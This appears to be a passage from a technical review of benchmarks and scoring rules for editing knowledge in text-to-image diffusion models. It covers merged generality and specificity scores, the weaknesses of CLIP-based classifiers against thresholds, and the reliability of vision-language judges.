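If we assume that the entries' scores have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, the standard error is 28 / √104 ≈ 2.7 points, which measures the uncertainty of their average. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so TIME's generality of 69% would have a range of roughly 64% to 74%.

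The assumed standard deviation of 28 points has some support. He et al., who introduced EmbEdit, reran TIME on the same 104 entries and reported a generality of 69.93% ± 2.72. They call their ± figures standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another. Several of the figures are too large to be chance variation between seeds, so they are probably standard errors across entries. If so, the standard deviation across entries is 2.72 × √104, or about 28 points. The standard deviation would be largest, at 46 points, if every edit spread either to all its positives or to none. The interval would then extend nine points on each side.

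Halving the interval would take four times as many entries. Even then, it would apply only to edits similar to TIMED's. The calculation assumes a random sample of the edits people might want, but TIMED's entries were written by hand and then filtered.

The uncertainty in a comparison of two methods depends on how the difference between their scores varies across entries. If both methods do badly on the same edits, the shared difficulty cancels out, and the comparison is more precise than either score. The published tables contain only averages, so they allow only a rougher check. In the tests by Arad and colleagues, ReFACT beat TIME by 24 points on generality, far more than the choice of entries could plausibly explain. Its lead on specificity was 3.2 points. If each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points and the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about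 3.5 points, so this lead could be due to the choice of entries.

Newer benchmarks spread their images over more edits. UniKE, which Gao and colleagues built for unified models, has 5,535 test cases covering 2,971 edit subjects. The best overall rate of correct images is 18.5%, with a standard error of at most 0.7 points from the choice of subjects. UniKE reaches this precision with about a fifth as many test cases as TIMED has images, because testing another edit adds more information than generating another image of the same edit.

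### Merging generality and specificity

Generality and specificity tend to pull against each other, since a stronger edit spreads further among relatives and neighbours alike. Anyone who has to choose one version of a method needs a rule for weighing them, and the usual rule is an average. Three papers on TIMED use three different ones:

- Orgad and colleagues use the harmonic mean, 2*GS* / (*G* + *S*), where *G* is generality and *S* is specificity.
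- Arad and colleagues use the geometric mean, √(*GS*), and label it F1.
- Xiong and colleagues, who proposed EMCID, also report an "F1". They describe it as the mean of the two scores, and their figures match the ordinary arithmetic mean, (*G* + *S*) / 2, almost exactly.

In statistics, F1 normally means a harmonic mean, so two of the three papers use the label for something else. The choice hardly matters when the two scores are close. For TIME's headline results, all three averages give 68.7%. It matters a great deal when one score is poor:

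| | Generality | Specificity | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, 104 entries | 6.2 | 95.7 | 50.9 | 24.4 | 11.7 |
| TIME with a very strong penalty on changes, 8 tuning entries | 33.1 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| Invented method A | 95.0 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| Invented method B | 69.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |

The first row is an unedited model. It fails at the task, but its arithmetic mean is 51% because it leaves the neighbouring pictures unchanged. Arad and colleagues report its geometric mean as 24.37, and a reader who sees only that merged score could mistake the model for a weak editing method. The choice of average can also change which method ranks first, as the two invented methods show. Method A turns half of the neighbouring pictures into something else, but it scores higher than method B on the arithmetic and geometric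 means and lower only on the harmonic mean.

None of the three averages includes efficacy. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, EMCID had a higher merged score than UCE on TIMED (77.12 against 73.64) but made the requested edit less often, with an efficacy of 81.58% against 91.54%. A provider who mainly cares about the exact prompt in the edit would prefer UCE despite its lower merged score.

These choices can affect the design of a method. Arad and colleagues used the geometric mean to choose which layer of the text encoder ReFACT should edit. On TIMED's eight tuning entries, layer 9 scored 81.7% and layer 10 scored 81.6%, so they chose layer 9. The harmonic mean would have put layer 10 ahead by an equally small margin. Eight entries are too few for either average to show which layer is better, so efficacy, which was 99.0% for layer 10 and 94.5% for layer 9, would have been a sensible tie-breaker.

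The order of averaging also affects the merged score. The published merged scores combine the benchmark's average generality with its average specificity. If one edit has 100% generality and 0% specificity and another has the reverse, both averages are 50%, and any mean of the two is also 50%. Yet neither edit is useful, because the first changes every neighbouring prompt it should leave alone and the second doesn't carry over to any related prompt. Merging the two scores within each entry before averaging would give zero with the harmonic or geometric mean, which is a fairer result for two useless edits.

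### The best published scores

The highest scores on the full TIMED test set still date from 2023 and 2024. The table lists results for single edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, grouped by the paper that reported them. The last column shows how far specificity fell compared with the unedited model in the same paper.

| Reported in the paper on | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | Loss of specificity |
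|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2023 | TIME | 88.1% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 21.8 points |
| ReFACT, 2023 | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 19.7 points |
| ReFACT, 2023 | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 16.5 points |
| EMCID, 2024 | ReFACT | 92.1% | 81.8% | 78.8% | 16.8 points |
| EMCID, 2024 | UCE | 91.5% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 23.9 points |
| EMCID, 2024 | EMCID | 81.6% | 81.0% | 73.3% | 22.3 points |
| EmbEdit, 2024 | TIME | 87.2% | 69.9% | 66.5% | 22.1 points |
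| EmbEdit, 2024 | EmbEdit | 93.2% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 11.5 points |

ReFACT has the best raw score in every column, and all of these scores come from its own paper's tests with the large classifier. Its efficacy and generality were about six points lower in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. EmbEdit's results come from the small classifier that Orgad and colleagues used. Its specificity is lower than ReFACT's, but so was the unedited model's, and EmbEdit's loss of 11.5 points from that starting score is the smallest in the table. ReFACT therefore leads on efficacy and generality, while EmbEdit probably affects neighbours least. The size of either lead is uncertain because the table has no test of both methods with the same classifier.

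He and colleagues compared EmbEdit and ReFACT on RoAD, but applied all the edits to one model in succession. The two methods scored about the same on efficacy and generality, while EmbEdit had higher specificity (88.2% versus 80.4%).

ReFACT and EMCID score highest for single edits on RoAD. Xiong and colleagues measured 94.1% efficacy, 89.7% generality and 90.6% specificity for EMCID, and 92.9%, 86.4% and 96.4% for ReFACT. EMCID's edits generalize slightly better but affect neighbouring concepts more. This difference almost disappears when generality and specificity are averaged, with arithmetic means of 90.1 for EMCID and 91.4 for ReFACT.

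On Stable Diffusion XL, EmbEdit has the best published TIMED results, with 92.9% efficacy, 77.9% generality and 87.7% specificity. TIME, the only other method in that test, scored just 51.4% for generality, which is measured on images from positive prompts.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly studied other questions or changed the scoring. In 2025, He, Liu and colleagues used RoAD to test how fine-tuning affects edits. They edited models with ReFACT, then trained the text encoder on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model, and a variant called DoRA. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, efficacy after fine-tuning was 82% to 84% with LoRA and 75% to 82% with DoRA. Arad and colleagues had measured 93.4% without fine-tuning, so most of the edits survived. On Stable Diffusion XL, efficacy ranged from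 17% to 49%, partly because ReFACT had worked less well on that model even before fine-tuning.

Gu and colleagues require a minimum CLIP score, which is a stricter test than having CLIP pick the closer of two texts. They use the unedited model to generate pictures of the target, for instance from the prompt "Joe Biden", and calculate the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the pictures' CLIP scores. A picture from the edited model passes if its score for the target is at least *μ* − 2*σ*. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 98% of the unedited model's pictures of the target would pass.

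UniKE uses a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to decide whether an image is correct, without a comparison text. The judge receives the image, a description of what the edit should have made visible and a question about it. UniKE scores the same edits in text more leniently, by checking only whether the edited model's most likely next token is the first token of the new answer. This difference in strictness may explain part of the gap between UniKE's 92% success rate in text and its 18.5% in images.

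## Whether the automatic classifier can be trusted

Every score on TIMED and RoAD depends on CLIP choosing between two texts. Suppose an edit should change "the U.S. president" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, and the edited model draws a white-haired man who looks like neither. CLIP still has to pick whichever of the two names is closer to the picture, so if the man looks slightly more like Biden, the edit counts as a success.

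Gu and colleagues call such a picture a false success. Their examples include images from ReFACT that had become more like the new person but still did not show that person. A forced choice is most misleading for partial edits like these, because a picture passes if it is closer to the new answer than to the old one.

A little algebra shows what the forced choice ignores. Let *x*, *s* and *d* be CLIP's vectors for the image, the source text and the destination text, all scaled to length one, so that the similarity of two vectors is their dot product. Then

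sim(*x*, *d*) > sim(*x*, *s*) means the same as *x* · (*d* − *s*) > 0

The classifier's decision depends only on the difference between the two texts. For "a dog" and "a green dog", that difference is roughly "green", so a patch of green can pass without any dog in it. For Trump and Biden, the difference between the two names in CLIP's space may include hair or setting as well as the face.

Comparing a score with the baseline and the oracle removes only some of these errors. Let *p* be the share of images that really show the edit, *h* the share of those that the classifier accepts, and *f* the share of the other images that it wrongly accepts. Then

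score = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (score − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

If the baseline's images never show the attribute and the oracle's always do, *f* is the baseline's score and *h* is the oracle's. The formula then estimates the true success rate as the share of the distance from baseline to oracle that the edit covers. This estimate is right only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on edited images as on the baseline's and oracle's images. Half-finished edits break that condition, because CLIP can easily tell that an ordinary picture of Trump isn't one of Biden, but can't easily do the same for a face halfway between the two.

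### A minimum score instead

The minimum score of Gu and colleagues, which they call the adaptive CLIP threshold, leaves out the old answer altogether. Each test prompt gets its own threshold, in four steps:

1. Before the edit, the unedited model draws 50 images from the destination version of the prompt, such as "Joe Biden reading a book". These serve as ideal images.
2. CLIP scores each ideal image against the same text, which gives 50 scores *s*₁ to *s*₅₀.
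3. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are μ = (1/50) Σ *sᵢ* and σ = √(Σ (*sᵢ* − μ)² / 49).
4. After the edit, the edited model draws images from the original prompt, "The U.S. president reading a book". An image passes if its score against the destination text is at least μ − 2σ.

In a hypothetical example, the ideal images have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so the threshold is 0.27. An edited image that scores 0.24 for Biden and 0.20 for Trump would pass the forced choice but fall below the threshold.

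Gu and colleagues estimate that generating the ideal images for the 1,500 test prompts of their own dataset, CAKE, takes 155 hours, although later users can download the thresholds. The new rule halves the time spent on CLIP comparisons, because CLIP compares each image with one text instead of two. It reduces total evaluation time by under 2%, not by half as they say, because each comparison takes 0.12 seconds and generating an image takes 7.32 seconds under either rule.

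To choose the cut-off, they made RoAD's role edits with ReFACT, generated images from the edited prompts and had Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model, label them. For each image, the model answered the question "Who is this person?" by choosing one of four names or "None of the above". One name was the role's new holder, and the other three were random people of the same gender. Gu and colleagues then measured how well each rule reproduced these labels:

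| Rule for accepting an image | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 38.15% |
| Score of at least μ − 3σ | 63.74% |
| Score of at least μ − 2σ | 64.15% |
| Score of at least μ − σ | 56.51% |
| Score of at least μ | 46.13% |
| Score of at least μ + σ | 38.36% |
| Score of at least μ + 2σ | 37.75% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying successes and one for identifying failures, so a rule that gives almost every image the same verdict scores badly. The strictest rule, μ + 2σ, must have rejected nearly every image. If it rejected all of them, its score of 37.75% means that Qwen-VL-Max labelled about 61% of the images as failures. Tossing a coin for each image would then have scored about 49%, well above the forced choice's score. The forced choice's low score fits ReFACT's efficacy of 93.4% on RoAD under that rule, since a rule that accepts almost every image scores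 badly when most are failures.

The threshold is clearly better, but it still makes many mistakes. Its macro-F1 of 64% means that it disagreed with Qwen-VL-Max on roughly one image in three, if the two accepted about the same number of images. The lead of μ − 2σ over μ − 3σ is too small to matter, especially because Gu and colleagues chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same images.

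The test reportedly gave consistent patterns when repeated with labels from a second model, Kosmos-2, and with labels from people. The human labels matter most, because Qwen-VL-Max could have made mistakes of its own. But all these checks used faces produced by a single editing method, so they don't show whether the threshold works for colours and materials.

### ReFACT and TIME under both rules

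The choice of rule can change which method looks better. Arad and colleagues tested ReFACT and TIME on TIMED with the forced choice, and Gu and colleagues tested them with the threshold:

| | Efficacy, forced choice | Efficacy, threshold | Generality, forced choice | Generality, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.27% | 25.77% | 6.21% | 50.85% |
| TIME | 83.23% | 84.52% | 64.08% | 79.06% |
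| ReFACT | 98.19% | 65.38% | 88.02% | 70.87% |

ReFACT leads by 15 points on efficacy and 24 on generality under the forced choice, but TIME leads by 19 points on efficacy and 8 on generality under the threshold.

Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same large version of CLIP, ViT-G/14, and they seem to have used the same entries. Gu and colleagues describe TIMED as having 147 entries, but their efficacy scores fit only the filtered set of 104. With ten seeds, TIME's 84.52% is 879 images out of 1,040, and no whole number out of 1,470 gives that percentage. Arad and colleagues used 25 seeds, but the number of seeds affects the scores far too little to explain the reversal.

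The edits themselves may have differed. Arad and colleagues edited different layers of the text encoder for TIMED and RoAD, and Gu and colleagues do not report which layer they edited. When Xiong and colleagues reran ReFACT for their EMCID paper, it scored about six points lower even with a forced choice. That is much less than the 33 points of efficacy that ReFACT loses here, so the scoring rule is probably the main cause of the reversal. Neither study scored the same images under both rules to confirm this, and until someone does, ReFACT's lead over TIME on TIMED is not secure.

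ReFACT may be especially likely to produce false successes because the objective it uses to fit an edit closely resembles the forced choice. Both reward an output for being nearer to one text than to another. In ReFACT's case, the output is rewarded for being nearer to "Joe Biden" than to "Donald Trump" and a set of unrelated texts.

On RoAD, ReFACT stays ahead of TIME under the threshold, but its efficacy drops from 93.4% to 39.1%, while EMCID's is 85.0%. Xiong and colleagues had found ReFACT and EMCID almost level under the forced choice. The RoAD results deserve more weight than the reversal on TIMED because RoAD's role entries are the kind of edit on which Gu and colleagues validated the threshold.

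### Where the threshold is too lenient

On TIMED, half of the unedited model's images from positive prompts pass the threshold, although nobody has edited the model. The problem is much smaller in datasets about people:

| Images from the unedited model that pass | Edited prompt | Positive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CAKE (famous people assigned to roles at random) | 0.00% | 3.09% |
| RoAD (roles and appearances) | 2.89% | 14.11% |
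| TIMED (mostly single attributes) | 25.77% | 50.85% |

This is probably because the classifier compares only *x* · *d* with the threshold, so every part of the destination text affects the score. A brown puppy matches "a green puppy" in everything but colour. Scores for images of green puppies also vary with pose, background and style. If the wrong colour lowers the score by less than two standard deviations, a brown puppy passes. A picture of Trump has much less in common with "Joe Biden", so its score usually falls well below the threshold.

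This explanation also fits the difference between the two columns. Positive prompts are often longer than the edited prompt. An unedited image can match the style and animal in "a pixel art of a green dog", for example, so the missing colour probably lowers the score less.

ReFACT still trails TIME after adjusting for the high baseline. If about 98% of ideal images pass, as they would with normally distributed scores, TIME's generality covers about 60% of the distance from the baseline to that ceiling and ReFACT's covers about 43%, which widens the gap between them from 8 points to 17. But a score of 79% on TIMED is much less impressive than it seems, because so many unedited images also pass.

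Specificity is also a weaker test under the threshold. For a negative prompt in CAKE, such as "flag of the United States", an image passes if it resembles that text closely enough. The unedited model passes about 95% of the time on TIMED's negatives, which suggests that Gu and colleagues used the same test there. An edit that turns cats green could easily pass this test, because an image of a green cat may still match "a cat" well. TIME's specificity is 76% under the forced choice and 82% under the threshold, but this does not show that its edits affected fewer neighbours in the second study.

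The two rules have complementary weaknesses, so one remedy is to require both. To pass, an image from "a puppy" would have to be closer to "a green puppy" than to "a puppy", which excludes most brown puppies. It would also have to reach the threshold for "a green puppy", which excludes most green patches without a puppy. Gu and colleagues did not test this combination, which would need no extra images and only one more CLIP comparison per image.

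### What a larger CLIP changes

The version of CLIP matters less than the classification rule, but the larger ViT-G/14 probably makes fewer false detections than ViT-B/32. In tests by Arad and colleagues, ViT-G/14 found the new attribute in the unedited model's images only about half as often as ViT-B/32 did in tests by Orgad and colleagues, who used the same image model and prompts.

It does not seem to achieve this just by being stricter, since the oracle's generality fell only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.3%. The gap between baseline and oracle, which shows how well a classifier separates images with and without the attribute, grew from 82.4 to 87.1 points.

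He and colleagues reran the experiment with two classifiers, which helps to separate the effect of the classifier from that of repeating the experiment. They measured an efficacy for TIME of 87.2% with ViT-B/32, within a point of the original 88.1%, and 83.2% with ViT-G/14. The choice of classifier therefore seems to account for a few points, whereas the change of rule accompanied generality shifts of 15 points for TIME and 17 for ReFACT, in opposite directions.

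A larger CLIP model does not fix the main weakness either. The forced-choice test that matched Qwen-VL-Max's labels so poorly already used ViT-G/14, which Gu and colleagues describe as the best open CLIP model. Giving the classifier more alternatives might help more than making it bigger. ICEB, the benchmark that Xiong and colleagues published with EMCID, uses a classifier trained on ImageNet's many categories, but none of them covers Joe Biden or a green dog.

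CLIP cannot classify the images generated from some prompts. When Orgad and colleagues tested edits to the gender of people in various professions, they had to drop "mover" because CLIP could not classify the images as male or female. They noticed this failure, but others may go unnoticed in a benchmark with thousands of images.

### What vision-language judges are asked

A vision-language judge can give answers that a similarity score cannot, including "none of the above". In UniKE, Gao and colleagues use a judge that checks each image against a criterion such as "The tomato sauce in the bowl must be blue." They instruct it to describe the image, decide whether the image strictly meets the criterion, state its level of confidence and explain the decision. Only the yes-or-no decision counts towards the score.

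The criterion states the desired answer, which might make the judge more likely to give that answer. The instruction to be strict has the opposite effect, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Gao and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's decisions with people's. Asking an open question ("What colour is the sauce?") and having a program check the response would avoid suggesting the answer to the judge.

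Other benchmarks show that agreement between automatic judges and people depends heavily on the form of the question. *GenOlympiad* (2026) compared its automatic evaluation with the majority answers of human annotators on 365 questions about generated images. They agreed 95.3% of the time on whether the image passed. But on 117 questions that require an answer grounded in specific evidence from the image, a judge asked directly, without that grounding step, agreed with people only 68.4% of the time.

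*NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests prompts containing words such as "no" and "without", found that judges' verdicts change when a question about the same image is negated. A researcher testing specificity could ask either "Is the cat green?" or "Is it true that the cat is not green?" Studies that word the question differently may get different scores from identical images, so each study should publish its exact questions.

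### How well judges agree with people

Judges are most reliable on the kind of attribute that most TIMED entries change. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how diffusion models produce their images, had people and a vision-language model judge label images made before and after interventions in FLUX. This task is close to judging a model edit, and the judge could compare each altered image with the original from the same seed. In experiments with a single human annotator, the judge agreed with the annotator on 81% to 99.7% of images for default colours, colour leakage and negation, but on 72% for counting objects and 63% for reflections. In one set of 85 images, the annotator labelled the reflection as gone in 44 and the judge labelled it as gone in 16.

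*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing Gemini-3-Flash's ratings of 500 images with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.87. Agreement was closest for prompts about objects, where most errors were missing attributes, and weaker where the image had to contain correct text. A vision-language judge is therefore better suited to checking an edit that turns roses blue than one that changes the lettering on a sign.

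A classifier's errors on individual images can largely cancel out in an average score. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), Gemini's labels differed from the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 items, or 14%. It rejected 95 items that people had accepted and accepted 73 that people had rejected, so its overall pass rate was only 1.8 points below the human rate. More than half of the disagreements concerned combinations of objects or relations between them, and another 21% concerned borderline visual evidence, such as a rose that is partly blue.

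The judge's errors do not cancel when successes are rare, as they are in UniKE. The best reported rate of correct images there is 18.5% when the model draws directly from the prompt, without first writing out the edited fact. If, hypothetically, the judge accepted 90% of correct images and 5% of incorrect ones, the true success rate would be (18.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 16%. If it instead accepted 70% of correct images and 1% of incorrect ones, the true rate would be about 25%. People could estimate both acceptance rates by labeling a few hundred images, which is little work compared with generating thousands.

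Agreement among automatic judges can't replace human labels. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three automatic judges which of two images gave stronger evidence of a particular value. The judges agreed with each other at a Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the best judge reached only 0.30 with the majority of people. People found the two images about equally strong in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of judges did so in only 5.

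Agreement with human reviewers rose to κ = 0.65 when the question was only whether the evidence was present. This favors asking a judge whether a dog is green rather than how green it is. It also means that judges cannot yet reliably provide the measure of degree that benchmarks lack.

Judges also tend to overlook defects. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a judge's ratings of how well images matched their prompts correlated with people's at 0.70, but the judge was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that people easily recognize incorrect anatomy, while multimodal language models have much more difficulty learning to. A judge may therefore accept an edit that turns a dog green but gives it a fifth leg. Catching edits that achieve the right colour by damaging the picture requires a separate measure of image quality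 or a human check.

Automatic judges do worse when they have to assess a change from one picture to another. *EditInspector* (2025) found that leading vision-language models were poor at assessing edits, including whether an edit had left artifacts and what exactly had changed. In *TECCI* (2026), a rater built with Gemini matched human evaluations 74.7% of the time. *TECCI* uses deliberately tricky edits, so simple changes may be easier to judge. But a judge that can confirm that a dog is green may still miss other changes to the picture.

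Newer judges can correct errors made by older classifiers. The automatic evaluator of GenEval, an established benchmark for text-to-image models, failed 227 images from the method introduced in *EPIC* (2026). GPT-5.5 reviewed them and judged that 190 (84%) met the requirements. It accepted 29 of the 41 images that had failed on colour. The review covered only failed images, so it could not find images that GenEval had wrongly passed, and GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient. Even so, the result suggests that a classifier chosen for one generation of image models may not suit the next. This is a concern for anyone planning to run TIMED on a new image model with a 2021 CLIP model as the classifier.

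### Faces and familiar scenes

Recognizing people is less predictable, and some models will not attempt it. Gu and colleagues chose Qwen-VL-Max partly because OpenAI had barred GPT-4V from identifying people. In an example from *FaceXBench* (2025), GPT-4o answered that it did not know who a celebrity was, even when given four names to choose from. If a benchmark scores such an answer as "not the target", it will count good edits as failures.

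Other models try but recognize very few faces. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B on four photographs each of several celebrities. The model named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once and Lionel Messi never, twice mistaking Messi for Ronaldo. Such a judge would fairly score an edit that makes Obama the head of a company, but would give zero to a perfect edit that does the same for Messi. Before a model judges role edits, it should have to identify every target person in ordinary photographs.

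The task is easier when the judge has a reference. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) gave a judge the correct answer and used it to check whether generated images showed the intended target. The judge's verdicts matched people's on 98 of 100 images. With so few images, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 93%, but that is still far better than the results for naming faces from memory. A role benchmark could store a few photographs of each new office-holder and have the judge compare the generated faces with them.

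The rest of the picture can also mislead a judge. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the faces of public figures in famous photographs with synthetic ones and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Some models named the missing person in up to 72.7% of their responses, and Kimi-K3 did so in 62.1%. Even when Kimi-K3 could tell that the new face on its own was not the original person's, it judged the whole photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. UniKE's judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, identified the altered element in only 26.9% of the full set of altered photographs when asked to check the people, objects and period.

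This kind of error could affect the scoring of role edits. A generated picture of a man at a White House lectern contains strong hints of a president, no matter whose face it shows. A judge might name the old president after a successful edit or the new one after a failed edit. The effect is probably weaker than in *Mandela-Bench*, because a generated scene is not a famous photograph that the judge has memorized. Cropping the image to the face before asking for a name would remove most of the hints.

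Familiar colours could cause the same trouble, since after an edit that turns strawberries blue, the judge has to report a colour that contradicts most of its training data. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) contains 575 pictures of objects in their usual colours and 575 in unusual ones, including a blue strawberry. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses many of the recoloured pictures with two questions, one about the colour in the picture and one about the object's usual colour. A researcher could ask a judge the first question about all 575 recoloured pictures and count how often it answers with the usual colour. That count would show how often the judge is likely to reject a successful colour edit.

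## Whether an edit spreads to related prompts

Even a perfect classifier would leave generality scores hard to interpret, because each score averages over prompts that make very different demands on an edit. The published benchmarks contain five kinds of positive prompt:

| What the prompt requires | Example | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The source wording in a new setting | "A pixel art of a dog", after an edit to "a dog" | TIMED, RoAD, CAKE |
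| A narrower kind | "A chihuahua", after the same edit | TIMED |
| A synonym or paraphrase | "Heir apparent to the British throne", after an edit to "the Prince of Wales" | RoAD, CAKE |
| Two edited facts at once | Two people in one picture, each with a new role | CAKE |
| A consequence of the edited fact | Tomato sauce, after an edit that makes tomatoes blue | UniKE |

Some prompts fit more than one row. "Puppy" is a narrower term than "dog", but many people also use it as a loose synonym.

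How far an edit should spread depends partly on its purpose. When Prince William became Prince of Wales in 2022, his wife became Princess of Wales, so a complete update would change both titles. All five positive prompts in RoAD's entry are for images of the prince, so a method can score 100% on them without changing whom the model depicts as the princess.

### How often the positives repeat the edited word

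The edited wording recurs in two of the five positive prompts for green dogs, all five for polar bears and four of the five for the Prince of Wales. Xiong and colleagues classify the prompts in TIMED and RoAD as templates, which are fixed phrases with a subject inserted by the writers.

A method that changes only what one word means can do well on such prompts. EmbEdit works this way, and its generality on TIMED (82.7%) was higher than that of TIME (69.9%), which can also affect related words.

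EmbEdit's score also gives a rough lower limit on how many of TIMED's positives repeat the edited word. Let *q* be that share. EmbEdit can succeed on at most 100% of these prompts. On the rest, its pictures are identical to the unedited model's, which CLIP classified as showing the edit about 12.3% of the time in the tests by Orgad and colleagues. Therefore

82.7 ≤ 100*q* + 12.3(1 − *q*), so *q* ≥ 70.4 / 87.7 ≈ 0.80

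If He and colleagues used TIMED's prompts unchanged, and 12.3% is about right for the prompts without the edited word, then at least four in five positive prompts must repeat that word or part of it. TIMED's generality score therefore mainly tests whether an edit carries over to new settings. Scoring prompts with and without the edited word separately would require no new images and would show which methods' edits spread to prompts that don't contain it.

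### How an edit reaches other words

Each word's stored embedding contains some of its own defaults, such as an object's usual colour. He et al. collected 100 objects that are usually red and 100 that are usually yellow, and trained a simple classifier to predict the colour from the embedding of the object's name. It was 90% accurate on objects it had not seen. Changing the default for "dog" therefore does not necessarily change the default for "puppy".

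TIME can reach "puppy" because it changes matrices that process every word. Suppose, for simplicity, that the source prompt is a single token with vector *c*, that *W* is the old key matrix and that *k*\* is the key the token should have after the edit. It follows from the solution derived by Orgad and colleagues that the key of any other token, with vector *x*, changes by

(*k*\* − *Wc*) × (*c* · *x*) / (λ + *c* · *c*)

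Here λ is the strength of the penalty on changes. The first factor is the change wanted for "dog", and the rest is a number that grows with the overlap between *x* and the vector for "dog". If "chihuahua" has a similar vector, it receives most of the change, but so does "wolf" if its vector is equally similar, because the formula doesn't account for which words should follow the edit.

ReFACT and EMCID work on a similar principle inside the text encoder. They attach the edit to the last token of the subject, which in "the president of the United States" is "States". The more similar a later prompt's key is to the one used for the edit, the more the edited layer returns the new value. "The American president" means the same thing but ends in a different word, so it may produce a different key.

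Arad and colleagues show that ReFACT's edits can still spread to prompts that use different but related words. After they edited a model to depict Canada's prime minister as Beyoncé, prompts with the abbreviation "PM" also produced her. An edit to "a cat" also changed the images for "kitten", and an edit to "apple" changed those for "Granny Smith". Because these pictures were selected, they show that edits can spread this way but not how often they do.

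They also tried prompts whose correct result is less clear. After they edited the model to show the president of the United States as Joe Biden, "a president" and "the president" gave mostly the same pictures as before. A few seeds that had produced Donald Trump now produced a generic president who was neither Trump nor Biden. A benchmark that labels every prompt positive or negative can't classify "the president" well, because the phrase sometimes refers to the president of the United States and sometimes does not.

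### CAKE: paraphrases and pairs of people

Gu and colleagues built CAKE, short for Counterfactual Assessment of Text-to-image Knowledge Editing, to separate the kinds of spread that one generality score combines. It has 100 entries, each of which gives a role to a famous person who does not hold it. The first entry makes Tim Cook president of the United States and has 15 test prompts:

| Test | Prompts | Example |
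|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1 | The president of the United States |
| Generality | 5 | The president of the United States eating an apple |
| KgeMap (paraphrases) | 3 | The leader of the United States running in the streets |
| Compo (two edited people) | 3 | The president of United States and the Titanic male lead hiking in the mountains |
| Specificity | 3 | Flag of the United States |

Gu and colleagues had ChatGPT list 20 influential people and 100 roles, then paired them at random. They checked by hand that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw the 20 people. For the second-to-last example in the table, they edited the same model a second time to turn the male lead of *Titanic* into Jeff Bezos. The picture should then show Cook and Bezos together.

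Random pairing makes it very unlikely that the unedited model already draws the new person. It also makes the edits harder than most real updates, because little in the training pictures connects Tim Cook with the presidency.

These are the results from 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored with the adaptive threshold:

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Paraphrases | Two people | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
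| Unedited model | 0.00% | 3.09% | 3.10% | 1.73% | 96.90% |
| TIME | 3.50% | 12.68% | 10.37% | 4.80% | 85.80% |
| ReFACT | 33.70% | 42.46% | 34.10% | 35.73% | 31.19% |
| EMCID | 82.60% | 48.48% | 39.43% | 40.83% | 19.97% |
| MPE | 94.40% | 88.84% | 63.07% | 72.70% | 71.20% |

TIME had to run in the version that Arad and colleagues adapted for RoAD, and it failed almost completely.

Gu and colleagues conclude that existing methods learn a "text mapping", which links one phrase to another, instead of a "knowledge mapping", which would hold for any wording. EMCID's fall from 82.60% efficacy to 39.43% on paraphrased prompts is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because those prompts also put the person in a new scene. New scenes alone, with the role's wording unchanged, reduce EMCID's score to 48.48%. They therefore account for 34 of the 43 points lost, and paraphrasing accounts for the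 other nine.

Comparing generality scores with paraphrase scores isolates the effect of wording better. With the unedited model's scores subtracted, EMCID succeeds about 20% less often on the paraphrases, ReFACT 21% and MPE 30%. On this measure, the methods that edit weights handle new wording slightly better than MPE, although they succeed less often overall. EMCID's larger problem is that its edits often don't work in a longer prompt, even one that repeats the edited phrase exactly.

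EMCID's generality was higher on RoAD, at 69.2% under the same threshold. Part of the difference comes from RoAD's higher baseline, and part may come from its more plausible edits, so 48% is not a reliable estimate of the typical spread of an EMCID edit.

An edit can also fail on a paraphrase because the original model never connected the paraphrase with the edited concept. Xiong and colleagues found 140 less common names for ImageNet categories that Stable Diffusion 1.4 handled incorrectly before any edit. "Snowbird", for example, did not reliably produce the bird better known as a junco. Their benchmark, ICEB, keeps a general test prompt only if the unedited model's pictures pass an image classifier, and it treats the 140 names as a separate task.

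The CAKE paper doesn't report checking whether the unedited model understands its paraphrases. A researcher could check by prompting that model with "the leader of the United States" and "the head of Intel" and counting how often it draws the same person as for the original role. Failures on phrases the model already misunderstood would then be attributed to the model instead of the edit.

EMCID's and ReFACT's scores for two people are surprisingly high. If EMCID gets one person right in 48% of pictures and success with one person does not affect success with the other, it should get both right in about 0.48², or 23%. Its score is 41%. The same calculation gives 18% for ReFACT, but its score is 36%. Of the three methods, only MPE has a score (73%) close to the calculated figure (79%).

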